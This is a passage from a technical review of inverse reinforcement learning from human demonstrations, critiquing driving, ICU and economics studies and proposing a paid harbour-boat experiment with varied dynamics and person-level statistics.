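The scores are also weak evidence about which behavioural model is right. In the nine cities, with the largest reward, a method based on the Boltzmann model matched 49.9% of driving routes exactly, and one based on the maximum-entropy model matched 50.1%. The method Barnes and colleagues chose matched 50.3%. It assumes drivers weigh up all the options for the next ten steps and then follow the best route. They suggest this is closer to how people plan, which is plausible, but a gap of 0.2 points is little evidence for it. Yet confusing the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models can distort the inferred reward, as it did for the walker in the park.

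Rawat and Rust make a similar point about Zhao and Liang's study of taxi drivers in Shanghai. They think the study succeeded because road networks behave predictably and because it aimed only to match observed trips, not to predict what drivers would do if conditions changed.

### Drivers on a Californian highway

In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) studied how people drive among other drivers from second to second, which route choice leaves out. They used recordings from a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101, which give the positions of nearly 3,000 vehicles ten times a second over 15 minutes one morning.

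Huang and colleagues assume that a driver imagines a few possible paths for the next five seconds, predicts the outcome of each, and picks one by the Boltzmann rule. The candidate paths combine up to three lanes with eleven target speeds. The reward is a weighted sum of speed, acceleration, jerkiness, closeness to the vehicles in front and behind, and how much other drivers would have to brake, with a fixed penalty for collisions. Limiting the candidates to about 30 makes the probabilities easy to compute.

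They tested the method on 100 vehicles, comparing each driver's true position after five seconds with the predicted one:

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| A separate reward for each driver | 2.07 m |
| One reward for all drivers | 2.68 m |
| Standard traffic formulas | 4.50 m |
| Constant speed | 4.99 m |

The comparison favours the inferred rewards because it counts only the smallest error among their three most probable paths, while the other two models make only one prediction each.

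The test of the personal rewards is also less independent than it looks. Huang and colleagues cut each driver's 50 to 70 seconds of footage into 50 five-second clips. The clips total 250 seconds, so they must overlap heavily. They randomly chose 35 clips for training and 15 for testing, so most of the driving in a test clip usually also appears in the training clips. The low error shows that the reward fits that minute of driving, but it is weak evidence that the driver has a stable preference for, say, large gaps.

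The test of the shared reward was fairer, because that reward was learned from only 20 vehicles. The reward's accuracy also depended on the assumed dynamics. The recordings can't show how other drivers would have reacted to a path the driver didn't take, so Huang and colleagues simulated those reactions with a standard car-following formula. When they instead kept the other vehicles on their recorded paths, the shared reward fitted the training clips slightly better, but its test error rose from 2.68 to 3.17 metres.

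The features don't include where the driver is going, although this stretch of highway has an exit. A driver who moves right to exit could look like someone who gives up speed for a larger gap. Huang and colleagues accept that their features can't capture everything that matters to drivers. They also leave open whether their rewards would work in ordinary reinforcement learning, since they used them only to rank ready-made paths. The retraining test that is standard for simulated experts still has to be done.

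### Doctors in intensive care

The same problems are more serious in hospital records. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) tried to infer what doctors aim for when they decide how heavily to sedate a patient and when to take them off a ventilator. They used 707 admissions to a Boston hospital, 566 for training and 141 for testing. Thirteen features describe the patient, including age, heart rate and oxygen levels. Every ten minutes, the doctor chooses one of eight actions, each combining a ventilator setting (on or off) with one of four sedative doses.

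The reward has seven parts, which follow the guidelines of another hospital, and the method infers only their weights. Yu and colleagues compared the result with a reward that weights all seven equally:

| Part of the reward | Equal weights | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs within the normal range | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Sharp changes in vital signs | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.14 | 0.18 |
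| Keeping the patient off it | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Being off it with poor oxygen readings | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Keeping the patient on it | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Putting the patient back on it | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Doctors' actions matched in the test | 53.5% | 53.9% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors care most about stable vital signs and limiting time on the ventilator. The last row gives little support for this, because two very different sets of weights match the doctors almost equally well, and matching can't show which set is closer to the doctors' priorities. Three sets of random weights did much worse, at 14% to 24%, so the test can at least rule out some rewards. The largest weight is also puzzling, because the text describes time on the ventilator as a penalty, but the printed formula adds to the reward for every step that the patient stays on it.

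The inferred reward matched 99.7% of the ventilator decisions, but doctors rarely switch the ventilator on or off, and the test admissions average more than 1,000 ten-minute steps each. A rule that always left the ventilator as it was would be wrong only at the switches, so with three switches per patient it would also score about 99.7%. The sedation decisions are a more informative test, and the reward matched 54.2% of them. The match was lower for patients whose treatment went smoothly (44.5%) than for those who needed a ventilator more than once (63.4%), although Yu and colleagues regard the smooth cases as the expert ones.

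Their first attempt used apprenticeship learning, and it never converged on a policy. They attributed this to influences such as patients' personal circumstances, shortages of beds and doctors' individual preferences. For example, if a doctor takes a patient off the ventilator early because someone else needs the bed, and the record doesn't mention the shortage, the method will infer that the doctor dislikes long ventilation. A machine using that reward would take patients off the ventilator early even in a hospital with spare beds.

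Yu and colleagues also excluded patients who died, because many deaths had causes unrelated to ventilation or sedation. The outcomes in the remaining records are therefore better than those the doctors had in mind when they made each decision, and a cautious doctor may have been trying to avoid outcomes that the data no longer include.

The studies also cover a narrow range of hospitals. The review *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support* found six papers on treatment decisions in intensive care, two of which used IRL. All six used data on patients from US hospitals, and most relied on a single centre. Even a reward that perfectly captured those doctors' aims might not suit a ward with different staffing or customs.

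### Predicting the effect of a change

Economists use a method related to IRL called *dynamic discrete choice*. Rawat and Rust illustrate it with Denmark, which has long taxed new cars so heavily that past data are little help in predicting the effect of a lower tax. Economists inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then calculated what they would do under other tax rates.

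The method assumes that a person in state $s$ chooses the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$$

where $\varepsilon(a)$ stands for everything about the action that the person can see and the observer can't. If these hidden terms follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, and are drawn afresh at every step, the choice probabilities come out exactly as in the maximum-entropy model. The economist's version therefore has an explicit place for unrecorded causes. But many such causes last. A frail patient is still frail ten minutes later, and a driver who is late stays late for the whole trip. Rawat and Rust call the assumption of fresh draws restrictive and explain that economists make it mainly to keep the calculations manageable.

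Dynamic discrete choice has the same identifiability problem as IRL, so the more convincing tests compare a model's predictions with what people do after a real change. *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) describes an early test by Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise. A company's pension plan gave workers strong reasons to stay until 55 and to leave before 65. In 1982 the company offered a bonus to workers over 55 who retired. A model of workers' goals, fitted to data from before 1982, predicted the resulting departures better than a purely statistical model.

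Such models don't always predict better than statistical ones. Keane and Wolpin fitted one to the careers of young men aged 16 to 26 and used it to forecast their occupations from 27 to 44. Its forecasts were more accurate than a statistical model's for white-collar jobs but less accurate for blue-collar jobs.

Lee, Sudhir and Wang adapted AIRL, an IRL method, to people who read serialised fiction and decide after each episode whether to continue. They fixed the reward for stopping at zero as an anchor. Rawat and Rust report that the model, fitted to a control group, accurately predicted how a treatment group would change its behaviour in a field experiment.

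### School subsidies in Mexico

Todd and Wolpin carried out the best-known test of this kind. In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended at least 85% of school days. To evaluate it, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive the programme and 186 to a control group. Payments to the first group began in autumn 1998 and averaged 55 US dollars a month, about a quarter of a typical family's income. Most of the money depended on school attendance. Because the assignment was random, the difference between the two groups measures the programme's effect.

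Todd and Wolpin fitted their model only to families who had received nothing, which meant the control group and the other group before the payments started. These families paid no school fees, so there was no variation in the price of school from which to learn how a subsidy would work. But a child in school can't earn a wage, and wages differed between families. In a simplified version of the model, a family values schooling at α pesos on average, with a spread of σ between families. The child could earn $w$, and the subsidy is $b$. The probability that the child goes to school is

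$$P(\text{school})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha+b-w}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A subsidy of 20 pesos has the same effect as a wage that is 20 pesos lower. Suppose 50% of children attend where they could earn 100 pesos, and 69% attend where they could earn 80. A subsidy of 20 should then raise attendance from 50% to 69% in the first place, even though nobody there has ever received one.

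In the full model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child, and whether each child between 6 and 15 goes to school, stays at home or, from the age of 12, works for pay. Parents value consumption, children, schooling and help at home. Going to a distant secondary school has a cost, and pupils sometimes fail a year. The model also includes several hidden types of family whose tastes and incomes differ permanently, which partly accounts for lasting influences that the data don't record.

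Attendance was almost universal from ages 7 to 11 but fell to 48% of boys and 40% of girls by age 15. In the experiment, the payments mainly raised enrolment between ages 12 and 15. Todd and Wolpin report that their model's predictions closely match the experimental results. The journal version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006), validates the model in the same way and reaches the same conclusion.

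This is much stronger evidence than a good score on held-out trips, because the model had to predict the effect of a large new payment without data from anyone who had received it. Todd and Wolpin explain that a good fit alone would have been unconvincing, since researchers usually try several versions of a model and keep the one that fits best. They chose the form of the parents' goals partly in this way themselves. Testing the model against an experiment helps guard against this problem, but the test was imperfect here because other researchers had already published the experiment's main effects when Todd and Wolpin wrote their paper.

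The prediction also depends on assumptions about wages. Only about 8% of children aged 12 to 15 had paid work, and Todd and Wolpin could observe wages only for them. They had to infer what the other children could have earned, and estimated that the average wage offer was about a third of the average wage among children who worked.

Another assumption is that a peso of subsidy matters as much to parents as a peso of a child's earnings. In *Education Choices in Mexico*, Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2009) built a rival model that also uses data from the subsidised families. According to Todd and Wolpin, who discuss an earlier version, this lets the two kinds of income have different effects. But the subsidised families then no longer provide an independent test of the model. The two teams also treated the control villages differently. Families there might have kept children in school because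 they expected to join the programme later. Todd and Wolpin argue that such expectations would have affected behaviour in 1998 but not in 1997, and their model fits both years about equally well. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago found mixed evidence of such expectations.

Even a perfect prediction here would not resolve some of the ambiguity in the reward. In the example of the walker with two benches, suppose someone pays her 1 for each minute she chooses to stay in the shade. Under her true reward, she now leaves the shade 36% of the time instead of 71%. The decoy reward, which gives 10 for leaving the sun, predicts exactly the same drop. The payment adds the same amount to both rewards and does not change the dynamics, so the shaping that separates them still cancels out. Distinguishing the two rewards would require a change in the dynamics.

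A school subsidy is a payment of this kind. The Mexican experiment tested whether the model's behavioural assumptions and its exchange rate between money and schooling were right, and the model did well. Predicting the effect of a reform that made each school year easier to pass would have been a harder test of the reward, because that reform would have changed the dynamics. Todd and Wolpin restrict the reward to a particular form, which excludes most decoys, but the experiment doesn't show that the form is right.

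They also predicted the effects of other programmes, including double payments, a bonus for finishing junior secondary school, and income support with no attendance requirement. They found a payment schedule that should raise schooling more at a similar cost. The experiment tested only one schedule, so it supports these predictions only indirectly.

### Experts with a known goal

Professional sport is one of the few real settings where the goal is fairly clear. Rawat and Rust describe a study of tennis by Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong (2025), which assumes that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. This assumption let the researchers infer what servers believe about their chances when they aim in each direction, instead of inferring the reward as is usual. They found that professionals don't serve optimally, and they attribute this to distorted beliefs.

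These players are among the best in the world, with thousands of hours of practice and a lot of money at stake. If their beliefs are distorted, it is risky to assume that experts elsewhere have accurate beliefs about their environment. An IRL method that assumed accurate beliefs would have to attribute the same serves to a preference for hitting the ball in certain directions.

Rawat and Rust also cite laboratory experiments by Mu and colleagues, in which people made poor choices because their beliefs departed from Bayes' rule. Distorted beliefs therefore appear both in the laboratory and on the court, which suggests they aren't just a product of artificial tasks. But a person may not have the same distortions in both places.

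### Whether people drive in simulators as they do on roads

Studies that draw conclusions about real life from people recorded in a simulator depend on whether people behave the same way in both. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021) inferred a range of cost functions for each driver, because the same person drives differently on different occasions. This reproduced the drivers' behaviour in varied traffic better than a single cost function did. They describe their data as realistic, but the data come from people driving in a 3D simulator. The result is good evidence that people's driving varies in a simulator, but it doesn't establish whether the same cost functions describe how those people drive on a road.

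People may take more risks in a simulator than on the road because a crash can't hurt them, or they may be more careful because they know someone is recording them. Many simulators also give a poor sense of speed and no sense of braking, so drivers may misjudge what they are doing even if they want the same things as on the road.

Validation studies compare driving in a simulator with driving a real car fitted with instruments, using two standards. A simulator has *absolute validity* for a measure, such as speed, if drivers produce the same values in both. It has *relative validity* if a change in conditions shifts the measure in the same direction and to a similar degree in both, even though the values differ. Simulators often have relative validity without absolute validity.

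Relative validity is enough for many purposes. For example, a road engineer comparing how much two warning signs slow drivers can use a simulator in which everyone drives a little too fast. Inferring a reward requires more than relative validity, because the result depends on the measured values themselves.

Suppose a driver chooses how many seconds $h$ to stay behind the car in front. Each second of gap costs her $c$, because she arrives later and other cars cut in. The risk of a collision costs her $k e^{-h}$, which has the same shape as the risk feature that Huang and colleagues used. Her best gap is

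$$h=\log(k/c)$$

so an observer can read the weight she puts on risk from the gap she keeps:

| | Gap on the road | Inferred k/c | Gap in the simulator | Inferred k/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry weather | 2 s | 7.4 | 1 s | 2.7 |
| Rain | 2.5 s | 12.2 | 1.5 s | 4.5 |

Rain adds half a second in both places, so the simulator has relative validity. An observer who used only the simulator would correctly infer that rain makes her weigh risk 65% more heavily. But the inferred weight would be too low by a factor of 2.7 in either weather, and a car that used it on a real road would follow the vehicle in front by one second when she would want two.

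## The data and environments a convincing study would need

Hardly any study combines human demonstrators, a goal that the experimenter knows, and changes in dynamics large enough to expose a wrong reward. Ho and colleagues paid people to pursue a known reward, Hong and colleagues recorded people in a physics game, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour varied the wind in a gridworld with simulated experts. One experiment could combine all three elements and take each participant little more than an hour.

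Such an experiment would test its own hidden assumptions as well as the IRL method. The economist Vernon Smith (2002) points out in *Method in Experiment* that every experiment rests on such assumptions, for example that the payments are adequate, the subjects relevant and the instructions clear. If a method fails to recover people's rewards, the reason may be that one of these assumptions is false, so the design has to check them too.

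### Whom to record, and what to write down

A study needs several people for each task, and several at each skill level, because recordings from one operator can't show which of her habits other people share. Mandlekar and colleagues had only two operators at each of three levels, so the large gap between their best pair and their least experienced pair may partly reflect individual differences unrelated to skill.

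A study that makes claims about surgeons needs surgeons as demonstrators and a task that uses their skill, because a surgeon steering a toy car is a beginner. The 20 participants in Sagheb and Losey were university students with an average age of 24, who practised for up to five minutes. They are a reasonable sample of people new to a joystick, but we can learn little about experts from them.

A study of rewards should keep the original recordings, including idle steps, because some of those steps may have been deliberate waiting. In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) recorded demonstrations for a simulated robot that pushes coloured blocks around. The person at the keyboard chose one of 18 actions eight times a second, including doing nothing. When the researchers trained behaviour cloning to convergence, the robot got stuck in states where doing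 nothing was the most common recorded action. They fixed this by deleting the idle steps, which is sensible for imitation.

Other records help to separate a preference from something that looks like one:

| Record | What it helps to tell apart |
|---|---|
| The time and length of every pause | Waiting on purpose and stopping to think |
| Every practice attempt | A preference and an early mistake |
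| The participant's predictions of where a move will lead | A preference and a false belief about the dynamics |
| Her own account of what she was trying to do | A mistake and a private aim |
| The simulator's full state | A failed attempt and an unusual success |
| Who ended the recording, and why | A finished task and an abandoned one |

The demonstrator's predictions are easy to collect and especially useful, because most IRL methods assume that she knows the dynamics. A few questions after practice would test this assumption directly. Researchers could then fit the reward twice, once with the true dynamics and once with the dynamics she believes in. Her account of her aims is weaker evidence, since people can misremember or tidy up their reasons, but it may show that she was in a hurry or trying to teach.

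### Paying people for a known goal

Experimental economists deal with hidden goals by paying participants for outcomes. *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976) named the theory behind this method *induced value*. In a typical market experiment, each buyer gets a table of the cash she can claim for one, two or three units of an imaginary good. The good has no other use, so the experimenter knows what each unit is worth to her. *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (Smith, 1980) states the main assumption, that people prefer more money to less when the choice itself costs them nothing.

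Ho and colleagues did much the same in the tile experiment, where they paid people for points. The experimenter can then compare the inferred reward with the paid one, using STARC distance or retraining.

Payment also lets researchers assign goals at random. Suppose half the participants earn 10 points for a crate of fruit and 4 for a crate of timber, and the other half earn 4 for fruit and 10 for timber. Some people may have private reasons to prefer fruit, but random assignment spreads those people across both groups. The rewards that a method infers for the two groups, once put on a common scale, should therefore differ by about 6 points per crate, even if private reasons distort both.

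The experiment can also fix the discount factor, γ, which matters because a flexible reward can be very sensitive to a small error in it. After each recording, the software randomly picks the last move that counts towards payment, with a 5% chance of stopping after each move. A point that arrives one move later is then worth 95% as much on average, so γ is 0.95 for anyone trying to earn as much as possible. Participants may still be more impatient than that, but the experimenter knows which value the payment rule implies.

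What payment can't fix is the cost of effort. Smith distinguishes the gross value that the experimenter induces from the net value, which remains unknown because nobody observes what it costs a person to think and act. Say that reaching a goal earns 10 points, each move costs 1 point, and the trouble of making a move feels like losing half a cent:

| Pay per point | Value of the goal | Felt cost of a move | Cost as a share of the goal |
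|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 10 cents | 1.5 cents | 15% |
| 10 cents | 100 cents | 10.5 cents | 10.5% |

The programmed share is 10%, so a method that correctly inferred 15% would look wrong at the lower rate of pay. Running part of the study at a second rate would help show how much of the apparent error comes from effort, although higher pay may also make people concentrate harder. Market experimenters often add a small commission to cover the trouble of trading. In two experiments that Smith describes, it was 5 cents.

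Points without money can work too, since people like to win games, but Smith warns that the results then depend more on the particular experimenter, participants and task. Participants may also care how much others earn, so each should see only their own payments. The experimenter should tell participants whether anyone will learn from the recordings, because people behave differently when they think they are teaching.

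Success with paid points would show that a method can recover a goal people have accepted for an hour. A nurse's own aims have developed over years, may conflict, and may not add up step by step as points do. Smith expects laboratory findings to hold elsewhere under similar conditions, but says only evidence from other environments can establish whether they do. People's own goals can't be checked against a known reward, so the closest substitute is to make a randomised change and test whether the inferred reward predicts its effect.

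### Dynamics that can expose a wrong reward

Toyer and colleagues built the MAGICAL tasks to test whether a robot has learned what the demonstrator wanted. People demonstrate each task in a single setting. The robot then attempts the task in up to seven altered settings, which change the positions, colours, shapes or number of the blocks, or the dynamics. On a scale from 0 to 1, behaviour cloning averaged 0.64 in the original setting and 0.14 when the positions were random. GAIL, the original adversarial imitation method, fell from 0.72 to 0.22.

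These are severe tests of imitation, but changing positions or colours is a weak test of a reward. The decoy reward for the two benches makes the walker choose the sun 71% of the time from either bench, so exposing it requires changing what her actions do, not moving her starting point or repainting the benches.

MAGICAL does vary friction and the force of the robot's motors, but Toyer and colleagues describe these changes as subtle, and subtle changes can leave a wrong reward almost undetectable. All the demonstrations also come from one setting, so a method can't use a second setting to resolve what the first leaves ambiguous.

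A convincing study needs a task with a nontrivial reward. Toyer and colleagues criticise earlier IRL tests on altered robots for having trivial goals. In one, a four-legged robot learned from demonstrations with four working legs and then had to move with two of them disabled, but the goal was simply to run forward, which a programmer could guess without watching a demonstration. A better task would make people trade off several goals, in proportions that the experimenter can change.

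People should demonstrate under several quite different dynamics, and the experimenter should keep others back for testing. The training dynamics should be the ones that reveal most about the reward, which researchers can work out in advance with the principal angles or the active method of Villin and colleagues. Some of these dynamics will be strange. Smith defends strange experiments by pointing out that astronomers tested relativity during a total solar eclipse, and nobody objected that eclipses are rare. But a strange environment may well confuse the person demonstrating, a problem the eclipse test didn't have. Practice and the prediction questions partly guard against this.

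Before recruiting anyone, researchers should also check that the training dynamics reveal every part of the reward that matters under the held-out dynamics. Otherwise, even a perfect method learning from a perfect expert could fail.

### A design with 40 people and six dynamics

Suppose participants steer a boat around a small harbour drawn as a grid. They earn points for delivering fruit and timber, and lose points for entering reeds and for running the engine. The layout stays the same, but the boat responds differently in each of six environments:

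| Environment | What happens when the participant moves | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Still water | The boat goes where she steers | Training |
| North wind | The boat often drifts south | Training |
| East wind | The boat often drifts west | Training |
| Tether | The boat returns to its starting square after each move | Training |
| South wind | The boat often drifts north | Testing |
| Faulty engine | Half of all moves fail | Testing |

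With the tether, a move has no effect on the future, so choices depend only on the points for that move. The starting square changes between recordings, so the method can learn about different parts of the harbour.

Forty people, 20 of them beginners and 20 who have already played for three hours, each make 10 recordings in each of six environments, for a total of 2,400. Within each group, half earn more for fruit and half earn more for timber. A method learns from the 1,600 recordings in the first four environments. A claim about harbour pilots would need a separate group of pilots and a realistic ship simulator.

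Each person works through the environments in a random order, balanced so that every environment comes first for six or seven people. If everyone ended with the faulty engine, nobody could tell the effect of the engine from the effect of an hour's practice. Every recording lasts 40 moves, so its length carries no information about success.

The held-out environments allow two tests. In the first, the experimenter computes the best policy for the inferred reward and counts how many paid points it earns, which requires no human recordings. In the second, the experimenter checks whether the inferred reward and the behavioural model together predict what the same people did in their 800 held-out recordings. If the policy earns nearly all the available points but the predictions are poor, the reward is probably right, and the behavioural model is missing some of how people cope with the faulty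 engine.

### Counting people instead of recordings

A study with 2,400 recordings sounds large, but 60 recordings from one cautious person mostly show the same caution 60 times. Survey statisticians have a simple formula for this. If $N$ recordings come from people who supplied $m$ each, they are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

recordings that each come from a different person. Here ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation between recordings that comes from lasting differences between people. At ρ = 0, people are interchangeable. At ρ = 1, everyone repeats herself exactly. For the harbour study, $N$ is 2,400 and $m$ is 60:

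| ρ | Effective number of recordings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,400 |
| 0.1 | 348 |
| 0.3 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 79 |
| 1 | 40 |

The effective number is closer to 40 than to 2,400 unless ρ is below about 0.016, which would mean that people hardly differ. The differences between operators in Mandlekar and colleagues' study make that very unlikely.

The error is easy to make when reporting results. Suppose one method predicts behaviour better than another for 28 of the 40 people, or 70%. The margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Someone who treated all 2,400 recordings as independent and also found 70% would report a margin of less than 2 points. For the 20 beginners alone, the same percentage would have a margin of 20 points.

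More recordings from the same people would barely raise the effective number. With ρ at 0.5, making ten times as many recordings per person would raise it from 79 to 80, while recruiting 80 people and making half as many recordings of each would raise it to 155. A study with a limited budget could cut the recordings from 10 per environment to 3, which would lower the effective number only to 76. But a method that infers a separate reward for each person still needs enough recordings of that person.

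Sagheb and Losey pooled the recordings of all 20 participants, trained each method 50 times on random samples from the pool, and tested for differences between methods across the 50 runs rather than across participants. The differences were statistically significant, which is good evidence that the ranking of methods would hold for another random sample from the same 20 people. It doesn't show how much the ranking would change with 20 other people, which is the uncertainty that matters for a claim about human demonstrators.

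The same reasoning applies to the environments. For claims about unfamiliar dynamics, the harbour study has a sample of two environments, however many people take part. Researchers can repeat the analysis with each of the 15 possible pairs held out, provided that the remaining four environments still identify what matters. But the 15 tests share most of their data, so they provide much less evidence than 15 independent tests would.

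### The same tasks with three kinds of demonstrator

Orsini and colleagues found that some design choices ranked differently with human demonstrations than with artificial ones, but only two of their environments had both kinds. The harbour study could test this properly by running every method on three sets of demonstrations.

The first set comes from experts trained on the paid points. The second comes from 40 simulated people with errors of different kinds and strengths, such as short-sightedness or too much faith in the engine. The third comes from the participants. In each environment, all three sets have the same number of recordings. The researchers should choose the simulated errors before they see the human recordings, because agreement between the rankings would mean little if they could adjust the errors to produce it.

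They also have to tune each method fairly. Mandlekar and colleagues tested saved versions of each policy in the simulator throughout training and reported the best. They confirm that selecting a version in other ways lowers the success rate, and that selection is a serious problem on real robots, where testing every version is impractical. IRL applied to people faces the same difficulty, since nobody knows the true reward outside the experiment. The main results should therefore use settings chosen without the paid points, for example by how well the method predicts recordings from the training environments that were not used for training. A second set of results, tuned on the points, would show how much knowing them improves performance.

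Five methods make ten pairs to compare. The researchers count how many pairs change order between the trained experts and the people, then estimate how much of this is due to chance. They draw 40 participants at random with replacement, keep each person's recordings together, rerun the comparison, and repeat this many times. If a pair changes order in nearly every repetition, the reversal probably isn't due to who happened to volunteer. The methods should include behaviour cloning, since a reward that transfers no better than copied behaviour has little practical use.

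If a method recovers the reward from trained experts and simulated errors but not from people, either it fails to account for something about people or the participants were not trying to maximize points. The second rate of pay and the participants' own accounts would help show which. If the rankings of the methods agree across all three sets, researchers would have a good argument for using simulated experts alone to choose between similar methods, at least in similar tasks.

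### What existing recordings lack

The human recordings Orsini and colleagues used come from D4RL, a public collection for *offline* reinforcement learning, which learns from fixed recordings. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) provides 25 human recordings for each of four tasks with a simulated hand, along with a much larger set from trained policies. The collection is still in regular use. *AdamO* (2026) proposes a new training algorithm and tests it on the human, trained-policy and mixed sets for all four tasks.

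The table compares these recordings with Mandlekar and colleagues' robomimic collection and several other sources. DROID is a large 2024 collection in which people at several institutions remotely controlled the same kind of robot arm in many everyday settings.

| Data | People | Tasks | Variation in dynamics | Known reward | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL, human hand recordings | Apparently one operator | Four | None | Programmed, but not exactly the operator's aim | Several people, varied dynamics |
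| robomimic | Six operators at three skill levels, plus sets from one expert | Five simulated, three of them also on a real robot | None by design | Success or failure only | More people, varied dynamics, a richer reward |
| MAGICAL | The researchers themselves | Eight | Subtle, and only in testing | A score for each finished attempt | Independent participants, demonstrations under several dynamics |
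| Sagheb and Losey | 20 students | Three simulated, one with a real robot | None | Programmed score, with pay by the hour | Pay for points, varied dynamics, specialists |
| Ho and colleagues | 60 paid participants | Small grids with coloured tiles | None | Yes, with pay for points | Varied dynamics, harder tasks |
| DROID | Dozens of operators | Many | Different objects and rooms, but not controlled | No | A known goal, controlled changes |
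| US Highway 101 | Drivers of nearly 3,000 vehicles | Driving on one stretch of road | Changes in traffic only | No | A known goal, controlled changes, more than about a minute per driver |

None of these sources includes demonstrations by people who were paid to pursue a known goal under several deliberately different dynamics. The large real-world collections have the most people but the least control, while the small grids have the most control but the fewest people. More recordings of either kind wouldn't fill this gap.

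Real recordings have another drawback, which Fu and colleagues give as their reason for using simulators. A new policy will take actions that the recorded people didn't, and the recordings don't show what would have happened after those actions. Researchers then have to try the policy in the real world or estimate its performance statistically. In a 2017 competition on placing online advertisements, the estimates were so noisy that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline, even though the data set was unusually large.

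The quickest improvement would be to vary the dynamics of a simulator that already has human recordings. Researchers could bring operators back to the can task in robomimic with a heavier can, a slippery gripper or a slower arm, and pay them by an announced rule. They would also have to re-record the original task, because the operators may have improved since the first recordings and were not working for points then.

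### What to report

Much of the uncertainty about existing studies comes from missing details and costs nothing to avoid. A paper that makes a claim about human demonstrators should give:

- who or what produced each set of demonstrations, since labels such as "expert" can mean a trained policy;
- the number of people, their experience, and the number of recordings from each;
- the instructions, the rule for payment and the amount of practice;
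- the control device, how often it took input, and who decided when a recording ended;
- any recordings or steps that the researchers removed, and why;
- how they chose each method's settings, and whether they used the true reward to do it;
- results for each person, with margins of error that treat the person as the unit;
- results under the demonstrators' own dynamics and under new ones, kept apart.

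The data should include a code for each person. If researchers pool the recordings without these codes, nobody can later calculate ρ or check whether an average combines two operators with opposite habits and fits neither.

### Cost, privacy and smaller studies

The harbour study would cost only about $2,700, excluding the researchers' own time, which would cost far more. Sixty recordings of about 30 seconds take half an hour, and instructions, practice and questions bring the session to about an hour and a quarter. At the $20 an hour that Sagheb and Losey paid, 40 sessions cost $1,000. Three hours of earlier play for half the participants adds $1,200, and bonuses averaging $12 add $480. With 40 harbour pilots at, say, $150 an hour, the sessions alone would cost $7,500, and recruiting the pilots would probably be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

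Privacy is also hardest to protect when the demonstrators are specialists. Toyer and colleagues give the example of surgery, where few people are qualified to demonstrate and privacy makes data difficult to collect. They also warn that better imitation could make it easier to mimic a particular person. If a data set covers ten surgeons from one hospital, colleagues may recognise an unnamed surgeon from her years of experience, her pauses and her account of her aims. Deleting the pauses would protect her but remove data the study needs. A reasonable compromise is to publish the paid game recordings under random codes, and to keep the free-text answers and workplace recordings where approved researchers can analyse them without taking copies.

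Researchers who can't run the whole design can still run useful parts of it. The cheapest part needs no human participants. Testing every method on trained experts and simulated errors in all six environments would rule out the methods that fail even under these conditions and show whether the environments are informative enough.

A second option is to repeat the Lunar Lander study of Hong and colleagues with changing dynamics. The new version could change gravity or engine power between sessions instead of only moving the landing pad, keep each player's recordings separate, and pay players for landing close to the pad. Since the original players tended to misjudge gravity, changing it would show whether a method wrongly infers a preference about where to land from that error. Another ten players would be too few to estimate how common this mistake is, but they could reveal a large failure.

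If the study has to be scaled down, the second set of dynamics should be the last thing cut. A study with 20 people, two training environments, one held-out environment and three recordings per person in each has only 180 recordings. It would still test whether a reward inferred from people holds when their actions have different effects, which thousands more recordings from a single environment could not.
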